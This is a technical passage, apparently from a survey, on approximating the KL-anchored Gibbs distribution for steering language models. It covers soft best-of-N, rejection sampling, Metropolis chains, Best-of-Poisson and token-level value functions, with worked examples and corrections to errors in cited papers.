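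A probability can't exceed 1, so this reading requires rewards of at most 0. If the rewards have a known maximum, we can subtract it from every reward without changing p_β. In the two-output example, the rewards become −1 and 0, and the likelihoods are 0.368 and 1. The posterior probability of the worse output is 0.5 × 0.368 / 0.684, which is 0.269 as before.

Korbak and colleagues consider a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, p_β is the distribution of the base model's texts given that they are inoffensive. At β = 2, the likelihood is the square of the probability that the text is inoffensive, as if two independent judges had both approved it. A high β counts the same judgement several times, which makes sense only if repeating it would provide new information. With an ordinary reward model, exp(β r) may not be the probability of anything, and the posterior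 can be no more reliable than the reward used to compute it.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the main benefit of this view is that it separates choosing a target distribution from sampling from it. A steered model may produce bad outputs because the target was wrong or because the sampler did not sample from it accurately, and better sampling can fix only the second problem.

### What the anchor guarantees and requires

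If p(x) = 0, then p_β(x) = 0, so p_β cannot produce any output that the base model cannot produce. The penalty has the same effect, since KL(q‖p) is infinite for any q that gives such an output positive probability. This rules out little for language models, because the network gives nearly every token a small positive probability. The constraint matters more when the program excludes some tokens or invalid structures outright.

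The anchor also limits how much more likely an output can become. If the rewards span a range R, then Z is at least exp(β r_min), where r_min is the lowest reward, and so

p_β(x) / p(x) = exp(β r(x)) / Z ≤ exp(β (r(x) − r_min)) ≤ exp(βR).

The same limit applies to any group of outputs. With βR = 3 the factor is at most 20, so a group that makes up 0.1% of the base model's outputs makes up at most 2% under p_β. With βR = 10 the factor can reach 22,000, so the limit for that group is above 100% and rules nothing out. Oertell and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on the base model's samples may be inaccurate on the steered samples if the two distributions differ by this exponential factor.

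Best-of-N offers a similar guarantee. It can return x only if x is among the N draws, which has probability at most N p(x), so no output's probability grows by more than a factor of N. By this measure, a Gibbs distribution with exp(βR) = N is therefore no safer than best-of-N. The bound depends on moderate steering, which best-of-N can also achieve with a small N.

The distribution p_β exists only if Z is finite, that is, if exp(β r) has a finite mean under p. Alquier proves the Donsker–Varadhan formula for bounded functions, for which this mean is always finite. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* and *On the Injective Norm of Sums of Random Tensors* (2025) require only that the mean be finite. A text model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so the mean is finite for any finite reward.

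Z can be infinite when outputs are continuous and rewards are unbounded. Suppose the rewards of the base model's outputs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. Then Z = 1/(1 − β) for β below 1, and the mean reward under p_β is 2 at β = 0.5 and 10 at β = 0.9. For β ≥ 1, Z is infinite and p_β does not exist, because the penalty is too weak to stop J from growing without limit. Gaussian rewards have thin enough tails that Z is finite at every β.

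### Reasons for using it as a remedy

Sampling from p_β gives the highest mean proxy reward that any method can reach at the same KL divergence. Best-of-N generally falls short of it. In the earlier example with three outputs, best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.42 from p. The Gibbs distribution at the same divergence has β near 3:

| Distribution | Reward 0.016 | Reward 0.164 | Reward 0.820 | Mean reward |
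|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Gibbs, same KL | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Much of best-of-4's divergence from the base model comes from making the middle output more likely, though that output is hardly better than the worst one. The Gibbs distribution instead makes the output with the much higher reward more likely.

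The advantage can also be small. If the rewards under p are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the rewards under p_β are Gaussian with the same σ and a mean that is βσ² higher. The KL divergence K is β²σ²/2, so the gain in mean reward is σ√(2K). This equals the limit on any selection method in the analysis by Aouad and colleagues, and best-of-64 falls only slightly short of it.

Korbak and colleagues report that Yuntao Bai and colleagues found the mean reward to be roughly linear in the square root of the KL divergence throughout reinforcement learning, and say that the Bayesian view does not yet explain this. The Gaussian formula may help, because the relation holds exactly for Gibbs distributions with Gaussian rewards. The explanation is only partial, because a model in the middle of training need not be close to any Gibbs distribution.

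Bilal and colleagues argue from the σ√(2 log N) limit on the best of N draws that selecting among finished outputs is "fundamentally insufficient", and aim for the Gibbs distribution instead. But with Gaussian rewards, a Gibbs distribution whose KL divergence from the base model is log N gains the same σ√(2 log N). The gain grows slowly because of how much KL divergence is needed to raise the reward. A better sampler could reach a large divergence with less computation, but it could not reduce the divergence needed for a given gain.

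Anchoring to the base model also preserves diversity. Without the penalty, the optimal model always returns the highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward. A chatbot that answered every request for a story with the same highest-scoring one would be of little use. They also list earlier observations of less fluent and more repetitive text in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. The Gibbs distribution avoids collapse at moderate β because outputs with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities under the base model, and outputs with nearly equal rewards almost do. At β = 1, a score difference of 0.01 changes the odds by about 1%, whereas best-of-N with a large N strongly favours the higher-scoring output even when the difference is that small.

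For a translation or a summary, a user may want only the single best output. Korbak and colleagues answer that a full distribution still shows how uncertain the model is, and that the most likely output is often poor. The second point concerns the output with the highest p(x), so it does not show that the output with the highest reward is poor.

They also argue that the KL penalty accounts for most of the success of this kind of training. Reinforcement learning without the penalty degrades the model, while other ways of fitting the model to a target distribution work well without reinforcement learning. This supports keeping an anchor but doesn't establish that the exponential form is best.

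The Gibbs distribution also gives finer control over divergence from the base model. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* points out that N controls this divergence only coarsely. With two equally likely outputs, the better one has probability 0.5 at N = 1 and 0.75 at N = 2, and no N gives a value in between. By contrast, β can be chosen to give any probability from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1. In the diffusion method of Oertell and colleagues, the trained guidance network does not depend on β, so a user can change β at inference time without retraining.

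The optimality result concerns the proxy reward alone, so it offers no assurance about the true reward where the two differ.

### A Markov-chain model of reasoning

Bu and colleagues make a more specific case for Gibbs sampling, arguing that learned rewards favour common lines of reasoning and that maximising them eliminates the rare lines needed to solve hard problems.

Their model treats reasoning as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each state is a statement, such as an equation, and a path runs through L layers of states from a question to an answer. Each state has up to M likely next steps, each with a probability of about 1/M. Any other step has a probability far below 1/M² or is impossible. A path is easy if it uses only likely steps and hard if it includes at least one unlikely step.

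A path is valid for a task if it solves some of the task's problems, and correct for a particular problem if it solves that one. For example, comparing digits from left to right is enough to decide whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11, but deciding whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0 requires the harder path of doing the sums first.

Bu and colleagues' central assumption is that a valid path's chance of being correct on a random problem is proportional to the probability the base model gives it among the valid paths. They define a path's reward as its average correctness over all the problems in the task, which is what a scorer trained with squared error would converge to.

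Easy paths therefore always score higher than hard ones. Theorem 4.1 concerns a problem where every correct path is hard and branches off from a valid easy path. For any ε > 0, best-of-N fails on this problem with probability at least 1 − ε once N is of the order of M^(L−1) log(1/ε). It fails whenever the N draws include an easy path, because that path outscores every correct one. If the program instead selects the best of N candidates at every step, using the expected final correctness as a partial reward, an N of the order of M log(1/ε) is enough. Ignoring constant factors, for M = 10, L = 4 and ε = 0.01, these values of N are about 4,600 whole paths and 44 candidates per step.

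The theorem's assumptions already contain much of its conclusion. Paths that are more probable under the base model get higher rewards because the theorem assumes that correctness is proportional to that probability. The scorer also gives a path the same reward whatever the user's problem, while a real reward model takes the prompt as input and could learn that a problem needs a calculation. The theorem describes what happens when a score carries no information about the particular problem, which is a case of omission in the sense used earlier.

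Bu and colleagues propose sampling from the Gibbs distribution instead. Their Corollary 4.6 states that, for a small enough β, this sampling solves such a problem with probability at least ε′, while maximising the reward solves it with probability below a smaller ε. However, ε′ must be less than one divided by the number of paths that start from the question, so with 1,000 paths the guaranteed minimum is below 0.1%.

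Gibbs sampling also cannot correct the bias towards easy paths. Easy paths have higher reward, so by the ratio formula any positive β increases their probability relative to hard paths, compared with p. Hard paths can become more likely only by taking probability from invalid ones. Gibbs sampling does less harm than maximisation, but the unsteered base model balances easy and hard paths better than either.

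Bu and colleagues also simulated a small chain with four layers of two states. The table gives the share of paths of each kind on the target task, with N = 15 for best-of-N:

| Method | Easy | Hard | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.7% | 8.1% | 70.3% |
| Best-of-N at every step | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Best-of-N on whole paths | 21.0% | 7.3% | 71.7% |
| Soft best-of-N | 9.0% | 19.3% | 71.7% |

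Selection at every step nearly eliminates hard paths, as the theorem predicts. The other two results do not fit the theory. If 21.7% of draws are easy, a batch of 15 contains an easy path about 97% of the time, so best-of-N on whole paths should almost always return one. Instead, its results hardly differ from the base model's. Soft best-of-N, which approximates the Gibbs distribution, more than doubles the share of hard paths and more than halves the share of easy ones, although the Gibbs formula can only increase the ratio of easy paths to hard ones. The simulation is therefore not evidence that Gibbs sampling preserves hard paths.

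Bu and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not fully capture reward hacking or noisy rewards. Its reward is accurate on average and fails only on unusual problems, so the model does not show what happens when worthless outputs get the highest scores.

### Why direct sampling is impractical

For a language model, computing the numerator p(x) exp(β r(x)) for a given reply is easy. Turning it into a probability requires dividing by Z, the sum of the numerators for all possible replies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 replies of 100 tokens, and each would need its own reward query. For images, the sum becomes an integral over all possible images, and p(x) is also hard to compute.

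Generating the reply token by token doesn't avoid the sum. Choosing the next token with the right probability would require, for each candidate token, the mean of exp(β r) over every way of finishing the text. Bilal and colleagues describe the same obstacle for models that generate text by denoising, where the exact calculation would require running the rest of the process from every candidate state.

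Z is a mean under the base model, so averaging exp(β r) over a sample from that model gives an estimate of it. The estimate is poor when a few rare outputs contribute most of the mean. Suppose one output in a million has reward 20 and the rest have reward 0. At β = 1, Z is about 486, and the rare outputs make up 99.8% of p_β. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none of them, and the estimate of Z will then be 1. Soft best-of-N draws N outputs and chooses one with probability proportional to exp(β r). It relies on the same kind of average, so its accuracy depends on whether N is large enough to include the outputs that dominate p_β.

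## Random selection among whole outputs and how fast it converges

Soft best-of-N approximates the Gibbs distribution p_β by choosing at random from one batch of draws. The distribution of its output converges to p_β as the batch grows, so the compute it needs depends on how large the batch must be for a close approximation.

### Soft best-of-N and its exact distribution

The procedure has three steps:

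1. Draw N outputs x₁, …, x_N independently from the base model p.
2. Query the oracle for each score and compute the weights exp(β r(x₁)), …, exp(β r(x_N)).
3. Return one of the N outputs at random, choosing each with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all N weights.

At β = 0, all the weights are equal, so the result is an ordinary draw from p. As β tends to infinity, the probability of selecting the highest-scoring output tends to 1, and the procedure becomes best-of-N. For any β in between, a larger N brings the output's distribution closer to p_β.

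We write p_{N,β} for the distribution of the returned output. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* derives it exactly. The probability that the first draw is x and that step 3 selects it is p(x) times the mean of

exp(β r(x)) / (exp(β r(x)) + the sum of the other N − 1 weights).

Each of the N positions in the batch contributes the same amount, so p_{N,β}(x) is N times this probability. The result is easier to read in terms of the ratio w(x) = p_β(x)/p(x), which equals exp(β r(x))/Z. Dividing every weight by Z gives

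p_{N,β}(x) = p_β(x) × E[1/A], where A = (w(x) + w(X₂) + … + w(X_N))/N,

and X₂, …, X_N are independent draws from p. The quantity A is the average ratio in a batch that already contains x. Under the base model the mean of w is 1, so A approaches 1 as N grows and p_{N,β}(x) approaches p_β(x).

In the earlier example with two equally likely outputs, rewards 0 and 1 and β = 1, the Gibbs distribution assigns probability 0.731 to the better output. With N = 2, both draws are the better output a quarter of the time. Half the time the batch contains one of each, and step 3 then selects the better one with probability 0.731. Soft best-of-2 therefore returns the better output with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.731, or 0.616.

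### A bound on the distance from the Gibbs distribution

The exact formula leads to an upper bound on the KL divergence in three steps:

1. The mean of A is 1 + (w(x) − 1)/N. Since 1/A is a convex function of A, its mean is at least one divided by the mean of A (Jensen's inequality). Therefore p_β(x)/p_{N,β}(x) ≤ 1 + (w(x) − 1)/N.
2. Taking logarithms and averaging under p_β gives KL(p_β‖p_{N,β}) ≤ E[log(1 + (w − 1)/N)].
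3. The logarithm is concave, so the mean can move inside it. The mean of w under p_β is 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-square divergence of p_β from p.

The result is

KL(p_β‖p_{N,β}) ≤ log(1 + χ²/N) ≤ χ²/N.

Developers rarely know χ², but they can bound it if the rewards have a known range. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, χ² is at most sinh²(β/2), which is roughly e^β/4 for large β. Guaranteeing a KL divergence of at most 0.01 for any such rewards then takes about 3,700 draws at β = 5 and 550,000 at β = 10 under the bound. With 64 draws, the bound guarantees this only for β up to about 1.47.

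The inequality in step 1 also limits the loss of reward. Let M be one less than the largest value of w, which makes it e^β/Z − 1 if the highest reward is 1. Then p_{N,β}(x) is at least N/(M + N) times p_β(x) for every output x, so the mean reward under p_{N,β} is lower than under p_β by a fraction of at most M/(M + N). In the two-output example, M is 0.46, so the shortfall is at most 19% at N = 2 and 4.4% at N = 10. The true shortfalls are 16% and 2.7%. The argument requires rewards between 0 and 1. For unbounded rewards with thin tails, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives a slower rate, with an error proportional to 1/√N.

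### The true rate of convergence

The same paper claims that the 1/N rate for the KL divergence cannot be improved. By our calculation, both of its arguments for this are wrong in the May 2025 version. The upper bound is correct, but soft best-of-N converges faster than the bound implies.

The two-output example is small enough to compute exactly:

| N | Exact KL(p_β‖p_{N,β}) | Upper bound log(1 + χ²/N) | Exact total variation distance |
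|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.101 | 0.116 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.0000085 | 0.0021 | 0.0018 |

Between N = 10 and N = 100, the bound and the total variation distance each fall by a factor of 10, but the exact divergence falls by a factor of about 100.

An approximation for large N explains these rates. The mean of 1/A depends on the variance of A as well as on its mean, and that variance is about χ²/N. Including both effects gives

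p_{N,β}(x)/p_β(x) ≈ 1 + (1 + χ² − w(x))/N.

The total variation distance is therefore of order 1/N. In the KL divergence, the terms of order 1/N cancel because the mean of w under p_β is exactly 1 + χ². This leaves half the variance of w under p_β, divided by N², which is 0.084/N² in the example. The approximation is reliable when the rewards are bounded and N is large compared with the largest value of w.

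The paper's first argument uses a two-output example of the same kind to conclude that the KL divergence is approximately χ²/N. At N = 10 that would be 0.021, more than twenty times the exact value. The mistake is in an appendix, which computes the effect of the variance and then discards it as negligible. The discarded term is of order 1/N², but the formula multiplies it by N, which makes it as large as the terms the appendix keeps. Without the variance term, the approximate probabilities of the two outputs at N = 10 add up to 0.981 instead of 1.

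The second argument is a theorem that the total variation distance is at least a constant divided by √(N − 1). Its proof concludes that, for large N, p_{N,β}(x) is smaller than p_β(x) for every output x. This is impossible because both sets of probabilities add up to 1.

The inequality from step 1 of the upper bound also contradicts the theorem. It implies that p_β(x) can exceed p_{N,β}(x) only where w(x) > 1, and by at most p_β(x)(w(x) − 1)/N. The total variation distance is the sum of these excesses, so it is at most (1 + χ²)/N. For large enough N, this is smaller than any given positive constant divided by √(N − 1).

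The faster rate means considerably fewer draws, but the number still grows exponentially with β. χ² is largest when one good output has reward 1 and base probability 1/(1 + e^β), and every other output has reward 0. Under p_β the good output has probability 1/2. At β = 5, the good output appears about once in 150 draws from the base distribution, and soft best-of-N needs about 290 draws to reach a KL divergence of 0.01, compared with 3,700 under the bound. At β = 10, soft best-of-N needs about 42,000 draws, compared with 550,000 under the bound.

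### Distance from the base model

A batch that is too small for p_β makes the steering weaker than β implies. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that for every N

KL(p_{N,β}‖p) ≤ KL(p_β‖p).

Soft best-of-N therefore never moves further from the base model than the Gibbs distribution it approximates. The theorem also implies that the mean proxy reward under p_{N,β} cannot exceed that under p_β. This is because p_β maximises mean reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the base model, and the divergence of p_{N,β} is no larger. Together with the M/(M + N) bound, this confines the mean proxy reward to a range just below its value under p_β.

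Phan and colleagues also show how to estimate an upper limit on the drift without the base model's probabilities. They compute the KL divergence of each batch's N selection probabilities from the uniform distribution, then average over many batches. The mean is at least KL(p_{N,β}‖p) and exceeds KL(p_β‖p) by at most log 2, or about 0.69. A numerical search suggested that the largest possible excess may be closer to 0.15.

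In the two-output example with N = 2, the selection probabilities are equal half the time and are 0.731 and 0.269 the other half, so their mean KL divergence from equal probabilities is 0.055. The true divergence from the base model is 0.027 and approaches 0.111 as N grows. An earlier bound by Gholamali Aminian and colleagues, which uses only the range of the rewards, gives 0.38 here.

A bound based only on the range of the rewards doesn't reflect whether they favour common or rare outputs. Phan and colleagues tested a model with eight possible outputs and four reward functions, which ranged from favouring common outputs to favouring rare ones. All the rewards lay between 0 and 1, so the bound was the same for all four functions. The actual drift was small when common outputs scored well and much larger when rare ones did, and the batch estimate followed it closely. Averaging over 16 batches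 was enough for a reliable upper limit in their tests. Those tests used small artificial distributions, though, and the estimate cannot account for important rare outputs that are missing from the batch.

### Rejection sampling

Soft best-of-N is only approximate for any finite N. Rejection sampling, a much older method, returns exact samples from p_β if the highest possible reward r_max is known:

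1. Draw an output x from p and query its score.
2. Accept x with probability exp(β(r(x) − r_max)), which is 1 for an output with the highest reward.
3. If the program rejects x, return to step 1.

The probability of drawing x and accepting it is p(x) exp(β r(x)) exp(−β r_max). The last factor is the same for every output, so the accepted outputs follow p_β exactly, and the program never has to compute Z. The overall chance of acceptance is a = Z exp(−β r_max), so the expected number of draws is

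1/a = exp(β r_max)/Z.

Rejection sampling needs exp(β r_max)/Z draws on average, which is also the largest value of w, or M + 1. In the two-output example, exp(β r_max) is 2.718 and Z is 1.859, so the average is 1.46 draws. The chance of needing more than 10 draws is about one in 100,000.

The main difficulty is knowing r_max, which is clear for a checker that returns 0 or 1 but usually unknown for a learned reward model. If a developer uses a limit B that is too high, the samples are still exact, but the average number of outputs generated per accepted sample rises by a factor of exp(β(B − r_max)). At β = 5, overestimating r_max by one point multiplies that number by about 148. If B is too low, the program accepts every output that scores above it, so the accepted outputs follow the Gibbs distribution for a reward capped at B.

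### A Metropolis chain

The Metropolis algorithm, a standard method from statistical physics, can sample from p_β without knowing r_max. It keeps one current output and repeatedly considers replacing it:

1. Draw a first output x from p.
2. Draw a proposal y from p, independently of x.
3. Replace x with y with probability exp(β(r(y) − r(x))), or with certainty if y scores at least as high as x. Otherwise keep x.
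4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a total of k times and return the current output.

The base model's probabilities do not appear in step 3 because the proposals already come from p. With these replacements, if the current output follows p_β, so does the next one.

The chance of acceptance from rejection sampling, a, also determines how fast the chain converges. From any current output x, the chain moves to y with probability at least p(y) exp(β(r(y) − r_max)), which equals a × p_β(y). Each step is therefore equivalent to replacing the current output, with probability a, by a fresh draw from the Gibbs distribution p_β itself. Once that has happened, the chain has the right distribution. The chance that it has not happened in k steps is (1 − a)^k, so

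total variation distance after k steps ≤ (1 − Z exp(−β r_max))^k.

In the two-output example, a is 0.684, and each step cuts the error to 32% of its previous value. The chain starts from p, whose total variation distance from p_β is 0.231. After one step (two draws in total), the distance is 0.073, compared with 0.116 for soft best-of-2. With ten draws it is about 0.000007, compared with 0.019 for soft best-of-10.

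The proposals do not depend on the current output, so a program can generate them all in parallel and run the accept-or-keep steps afterwards. The Metropolis chain then needs the same generations and reward queries as soft best-of-N and differs only in how it chooses from the batch.

Its advantage is much smaller when good outputs are rare. The next table returns to the example in which the good output has base probability 1/(1 + e^β), and gives the draws needed for a KL divergence of 0.01, by our own calculation:

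| Method | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-N, according to the upper bound | 3,700 | 550,000 |
| Soft best-of-N, actual | 290 | 42,000 |
| Metropolis chain | 145 | 22,000 |
| Rejection sampling (exact, mean number of draws) | 75 | 11,000 |

All three methods use most of their draws just to find the good output, because at β = 10 it appears only about once in 22,000 draws.

### How many draws any selection rule needs

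Like best-of-N, any rule that returns one of N independent draws can multiply an output's probability by at most N. Its KL divergence from the base model is therefore at most log N. To reproduce p_β exactly, such a rule needs log N to be at least KL(p_β‖p), or in other words

N ≥ exp(KL(p_β‖p)).

Phan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis that, under broad conditions, roughly exp(KL) draws are also sufficient. The reason is that KL(p_β‖p) is the mean of log w under p_β. If log w is close to its mean for nearly all outputs from p_β, a typical output is about exp(KL) times as likely under p_β as under p. Together, these typical outputs have probability of about exp(−KL) under p, so the base model produces one of them about once in exp(KL) draws.

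The earlier example, where one output in a million has reward 20 and the rest have reward 0, fits this description. At β = 1 the KL divergence is 13.8, and exp(13.8) is about a million.

The estimate is much too low when log w varies widely. In the table's example at β = 5, p_β puts half its probability on a rare output with log w = 4.3 and half on ordinary outputs with log w = −0.7. The mean of log w is 1.8, so the estimate is about 6 draws, but the rare output appears only about once in 150 draws.

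The chi-square divergence errs in the opposite direction. By Jensen's inequality, 1 + χ² is never smaller than exp(KL), and it can be far larger. Suppose the rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and βσ = 3. Then KL(p_β‖p) is 4.5 and exp(KL) is 90, but 1 + χ² is e⁹, or about 8,100. The upper bound would require about 800,000 draws for a KL divergence of 0.01. Under p_β, log w has a standard deviation of 3, so 90 draws would miss many important outputs. It takes about e^7.5, or 1,800, draws to reach outputs one standard deviation above the mean of log w.

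The distribution of the rewards can matter more than β. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then at β = 10 the KL divergence is 1.3 and χ² is 4. The upper bound then requires about 400 draws, far fewer than the 550,000 that suffice for any distribution of rewards in that range. The large-N approximation suggests that a few dozen are enough. The number of draws needed therefore depends on how rare the outputs that are likely under p_β are under the base model, which β alone doesn't determine.

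To reach a KL divergence of K, best-of-N needs about e^(K+1) draws, and any rule that selects from a fixed batch needs at least e^K. Soft best-of-N therefore has no fundamental advantage over best-of-N in the number of draws it needs. Randomisation changes only which output is selected from the batch.

### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has one setting, μ, instead of the two that soft best-of-N requires, N and β. It draws a random number n′ from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, then runs ordinary best-of-N with N = n′ + 1. Adding 1 ensures that there is always at least one output to choose from, and the method generates μ + 1 outputs on average.

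We can derive the distribution of the winner's rank u, again between 0 and 1. The winner ranks no higher than u only if the one guaranteed draw does, which has probability u, and all n′ others do, which has probability u^n′. The mean of u^n′ under the Poisson distribution is exp(−μ(1 − u)). The product is u exp(−μ(1 − u)), and differentiating it gives the density

(1 + μu) exp(μ(u − 1)).

If the reward is the rank u itself, the Gibbs density is proportional to exp(βu). The density for a random N also increases exponentially towards the top of the ranking, where its additional factor 1 + μu changes slowly. A fixed N gives the density N u^(N−1), which has a slightly different shape.

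Khalaf and colleagues choose β so that the Gibbs distribution p_β has the same mean reward as Best-of-Poisson. They find numerically that the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson from the base model is then at most 0.007 higher than that of p_β. Because the mean rewards are equal, this excess is exactly the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson from p_β, so the two distributions are almost the same. By our own calculation the excess is even smaller, about 0.0007 at μ = 3. Best-of-4 has an excess of about 0.02 with the same evenly spread rewards.

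The result requires the rewards to be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Khalaf and colleagues say that this assumption loses little generality, because replacing scores with ranks makes any continuous distribution of rewards uniform. But a Gibbs distribution based on ranks ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so it differs from the target p_β.

In the earlier example with rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, Best-of-Poisson with four draws on average has a mean reward of 0.23 and a KL divergence of 0.36 from the base model. The Gibbs distribution based on the original rewards reaches the same mean reward at a divergence of only 0.20. Like best-of-N, Best-of-Poisson uses only the order of the scores and raises the probability of the middle output too much.

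### How close best-of-N comes to the Gibbs distribution

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, examine when plain best-of-N already produces a Gibbs distribution. For continuous rewards the condition follows from the two densities. Best-of-N multiplies the base probability of an output at rank u by N u^(N−1), and the Gibbs distribution multiplies it by exp(β r)/Z. These are equal at every rank only if

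r = b + ((N − 1)/β) log u

for some constant b. Rewards of this form have a maximum of b and fall away below it with an exponential tail. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that no other shape gives an exact match. With this shape, best-of-N matches a Gibbs distribution for every N, and each additional draw raises β by the same amount.

A real model has a finite number of outputs, so the match is only approximate. For d equally likely outputs with rewards of this form, the KL divergence of best-of-N from the Gibbs distribution is about N/(8(N − 2)d²). With N = 10 and d = 100, it is 0.000016. This measures only the effect of having finitely many outputs, since the rewards still have the ideal shape.

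Other reward distributions can leave a larger gap. For Gaussian rewards, we calculated that the KL divergence of best-of-N from the Gibbs distribution with the same mean reward is 0.11 at N = 4, 0.43 at N = 64 and 0.66 at N = 1,000. Scores vary less under best-of-N. At N = 64 their standard deviation is less than half of σ, while under the Gibbs distribution it remains σ. The gap grows slowly, roughly as half of log log N.

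The main theorem of Balasundaram and Rameshwar concerns long outputs. They model a text as a Markov chain in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, and they assume that the reward is a sum of terms for neighbouring states of the chain. For a text of length m, they set N = exp(mδ) for some δ > 0 and choose β so that KL(p_β‖p) = mδ. Then

KL(best-of-N‖p_β)/m → 0 as m → ∞.

Earlier work had proved this for independent tokens. It holds because best-of-N and the Gibbs distribution both concentrate on texts with nearly the same reward per token. The probability that the base model produces a text with reward s per token shrinks exponentially in m, at a rate that depends on s. With exp(mδ) draws, best-of-N can reach the reward at which this rate equals δ, and a Gibbs distribution with a divergence of mδ concentrates at the same reward.

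The theorem concerns the divergence divided by m, so it does not establish that the two distributions become the same. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, and two distributions that far apart may hardly overlap. In the Gaussian calculation with N = exp(mδ), the total gap grows roughly as half of log m, so it increases without limit even though it tends to zero when divided by m.

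The assumption about N is also hard to satisfy. With δ = 0.01, it requires e¹⁰ (about 22,000) complete drafts for a 1,000-token text and e²⁰ (about 485 million) for a 2,000-token text.

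## Sampling step by step with partial rewards

Soft best-of-N, rejection sampling and the Metropolis chain finish every draft before choosing among them, and the number of drafts they need can grow exponentially with the length of the output. A program that scores unfinished outputs can drop poor drafts early. With perfect scores, it could sample from the Gibbs distribution p_β one token at a time without discarding any drafts.

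### Why whole outputs become costly with length

Consider a text of m independent symbols whose rewards add up. Let each symbol be a copy of the earlier two-output example, with equal base probabilities, rewards 0 and 1, and β = 1. The ratio w(x) = p_β(x)/p(x) for the text is the product of the ratios for its symbols. Since the symbols are independent, the mean of w² is a product too, which gives

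chi-square divergence for m symbols = (1 + χ²)^m − 1,

where χ² is the divergence for one symbol, about 0.21. The KL divergence for the text is m times its value for one symbol.

| | One symbol | 100 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| KL(p_β‖p) | 0.111 | 11.1 |
| exp(KL) | 1.12 | 66,000 |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.21 | 2.5 × 10⁸ |
| Mean number of draws for rejection sampling | 1.46 | 3 × 10¹⁶ |

Any rule that returns one of N whole drafts therefore needs at least 66,000 drafts to reproduce p_β here. The upper bound for soft best-of-N guarantees a KL divergence of 0.01 only with about 25 billion drafts. If the program instead runs soft best-of-N separately on each symbol, we calculate that about 30 draws per symbol achieve the same total divergence. This generates no more symbols than 30 whole drafts would.

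*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* makes the same comparison for best-of-N, between choosing each symbol separately ("symbolwise" selection) and choosing among whole drafts ("blockwise" selection). If symbols have reward 0 or 1 with mean μ, the best of n draws at each symbol has mean reward 1 − (1 − μ)^n, regardless of the text's length. With μ = 0.5, two draws per symbol raise the mean to 0.75. Under blockwise selection, a draft of 100 symbols averages at least 0.75 only about once in 3.5 million draws. However, symbolwise selection requires a reward query for every candidate symbol, which takes a lot of compute when the reward model is large.

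The paper's Theorem 4, on soft best-of-N over blocks, mistakenly bounds the KL divergence by log(1 + (χ²)^m/N). The exponent m should apply to 1 + χ². At N = 1, soft best-of-N is the base model, so the true divergence in the example is 11.1, but the printed bound is about 10⁻⁶⁷. The paper's conclusion that the number of drafts grows exponentially with length still holds after the correction, because 1 + χ² is greater than 1 whenever the reward has any effect.

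### The exact next-step rule

The tokens of a real text depend on each other, and a reward model usually scores only the whole text, so the right probabilities for the next token depend on how the text might continue. Let V(prefix) be the mean of exp(β r(x)) over the completions x that the base model might generate from that prefix. For a complete output, V is exp(β r(x)), and for an empty prefix it is the normalising constant Z.

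The exact rule follows in two steps:

1. Add up p_β(x) = p(x) exp(β r(x))/Z over every output that begins with the prefix. The total is p(prefix) V(prefix)/Z, which is the probability under p_β that an output begins this way.
2. Divide this probability for the prefix extended by a token a by the same probability for the prefix alone. Z cancels, which leaves

p_β(a | prefix) = p(a | prefix) × V(prefix + a) / V(prefix).

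Since V(prefix) is the average of V(prefix + a) over the base model's next token, these probabilities add up to 1. Drawing each token by this rule produces an exact sample from p_β.

Suppose the base model begins with a or b, each with probability 1/2. After a, the final reward is 0 or 3 with equal probability, and after b it is always 2. At β = 1, V(a) = (1 + e³)/2 ≈ 10.5 and V(b) = e² ≈ 7.4, so the rule picks a with probability 0.59. But the mean reward after a is only 1.5, so a score that predicted mean reward would favour b, which is the wrong choice for sampling from p_β.

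*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) calls V a value function, and *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) calls it the optimal twist. A program can apply the rule without listing every token by using rejection sampling at each step. It draws a token from the base model and accepts it with probability proportional to V. In the 100-symbol example, this takes 146 symbol draws on average, compared with 3 × 10¹⁶ whole drafts.

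### Estimating the value of a prefix

Computing V is as hard as computing Z, since Z is one of its values. Programs therefore use an approximation V̂, also called a partial reward or process reward. *LatticeSMC* (2026), which concerns models that generate dance and music in chunks, lists three ways to obtain V̂. Some rewards have an exact value on a prefix, which can be used with no extra computation. A program can also generate several completions and average exp(β r) over them, which is unbiased but requires extra generation. A learned predictor takes little compute to query, but its accuracy needs checking.

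Developers often train the predictor by regression. They generate completions from many prefixes and fit V̂(prefix) to the observed exp(β r) by squared error. The mean minimises squared error, so V̂ converges to V with unlimited data and a flexible enough network. In practice the training targets are noisy. *LatticeSMC* trained a small network on 4,000 prefixes with eight completions each, and the standard error of log V in its targets was about 0.5, which is a factor of 1.6 in V.

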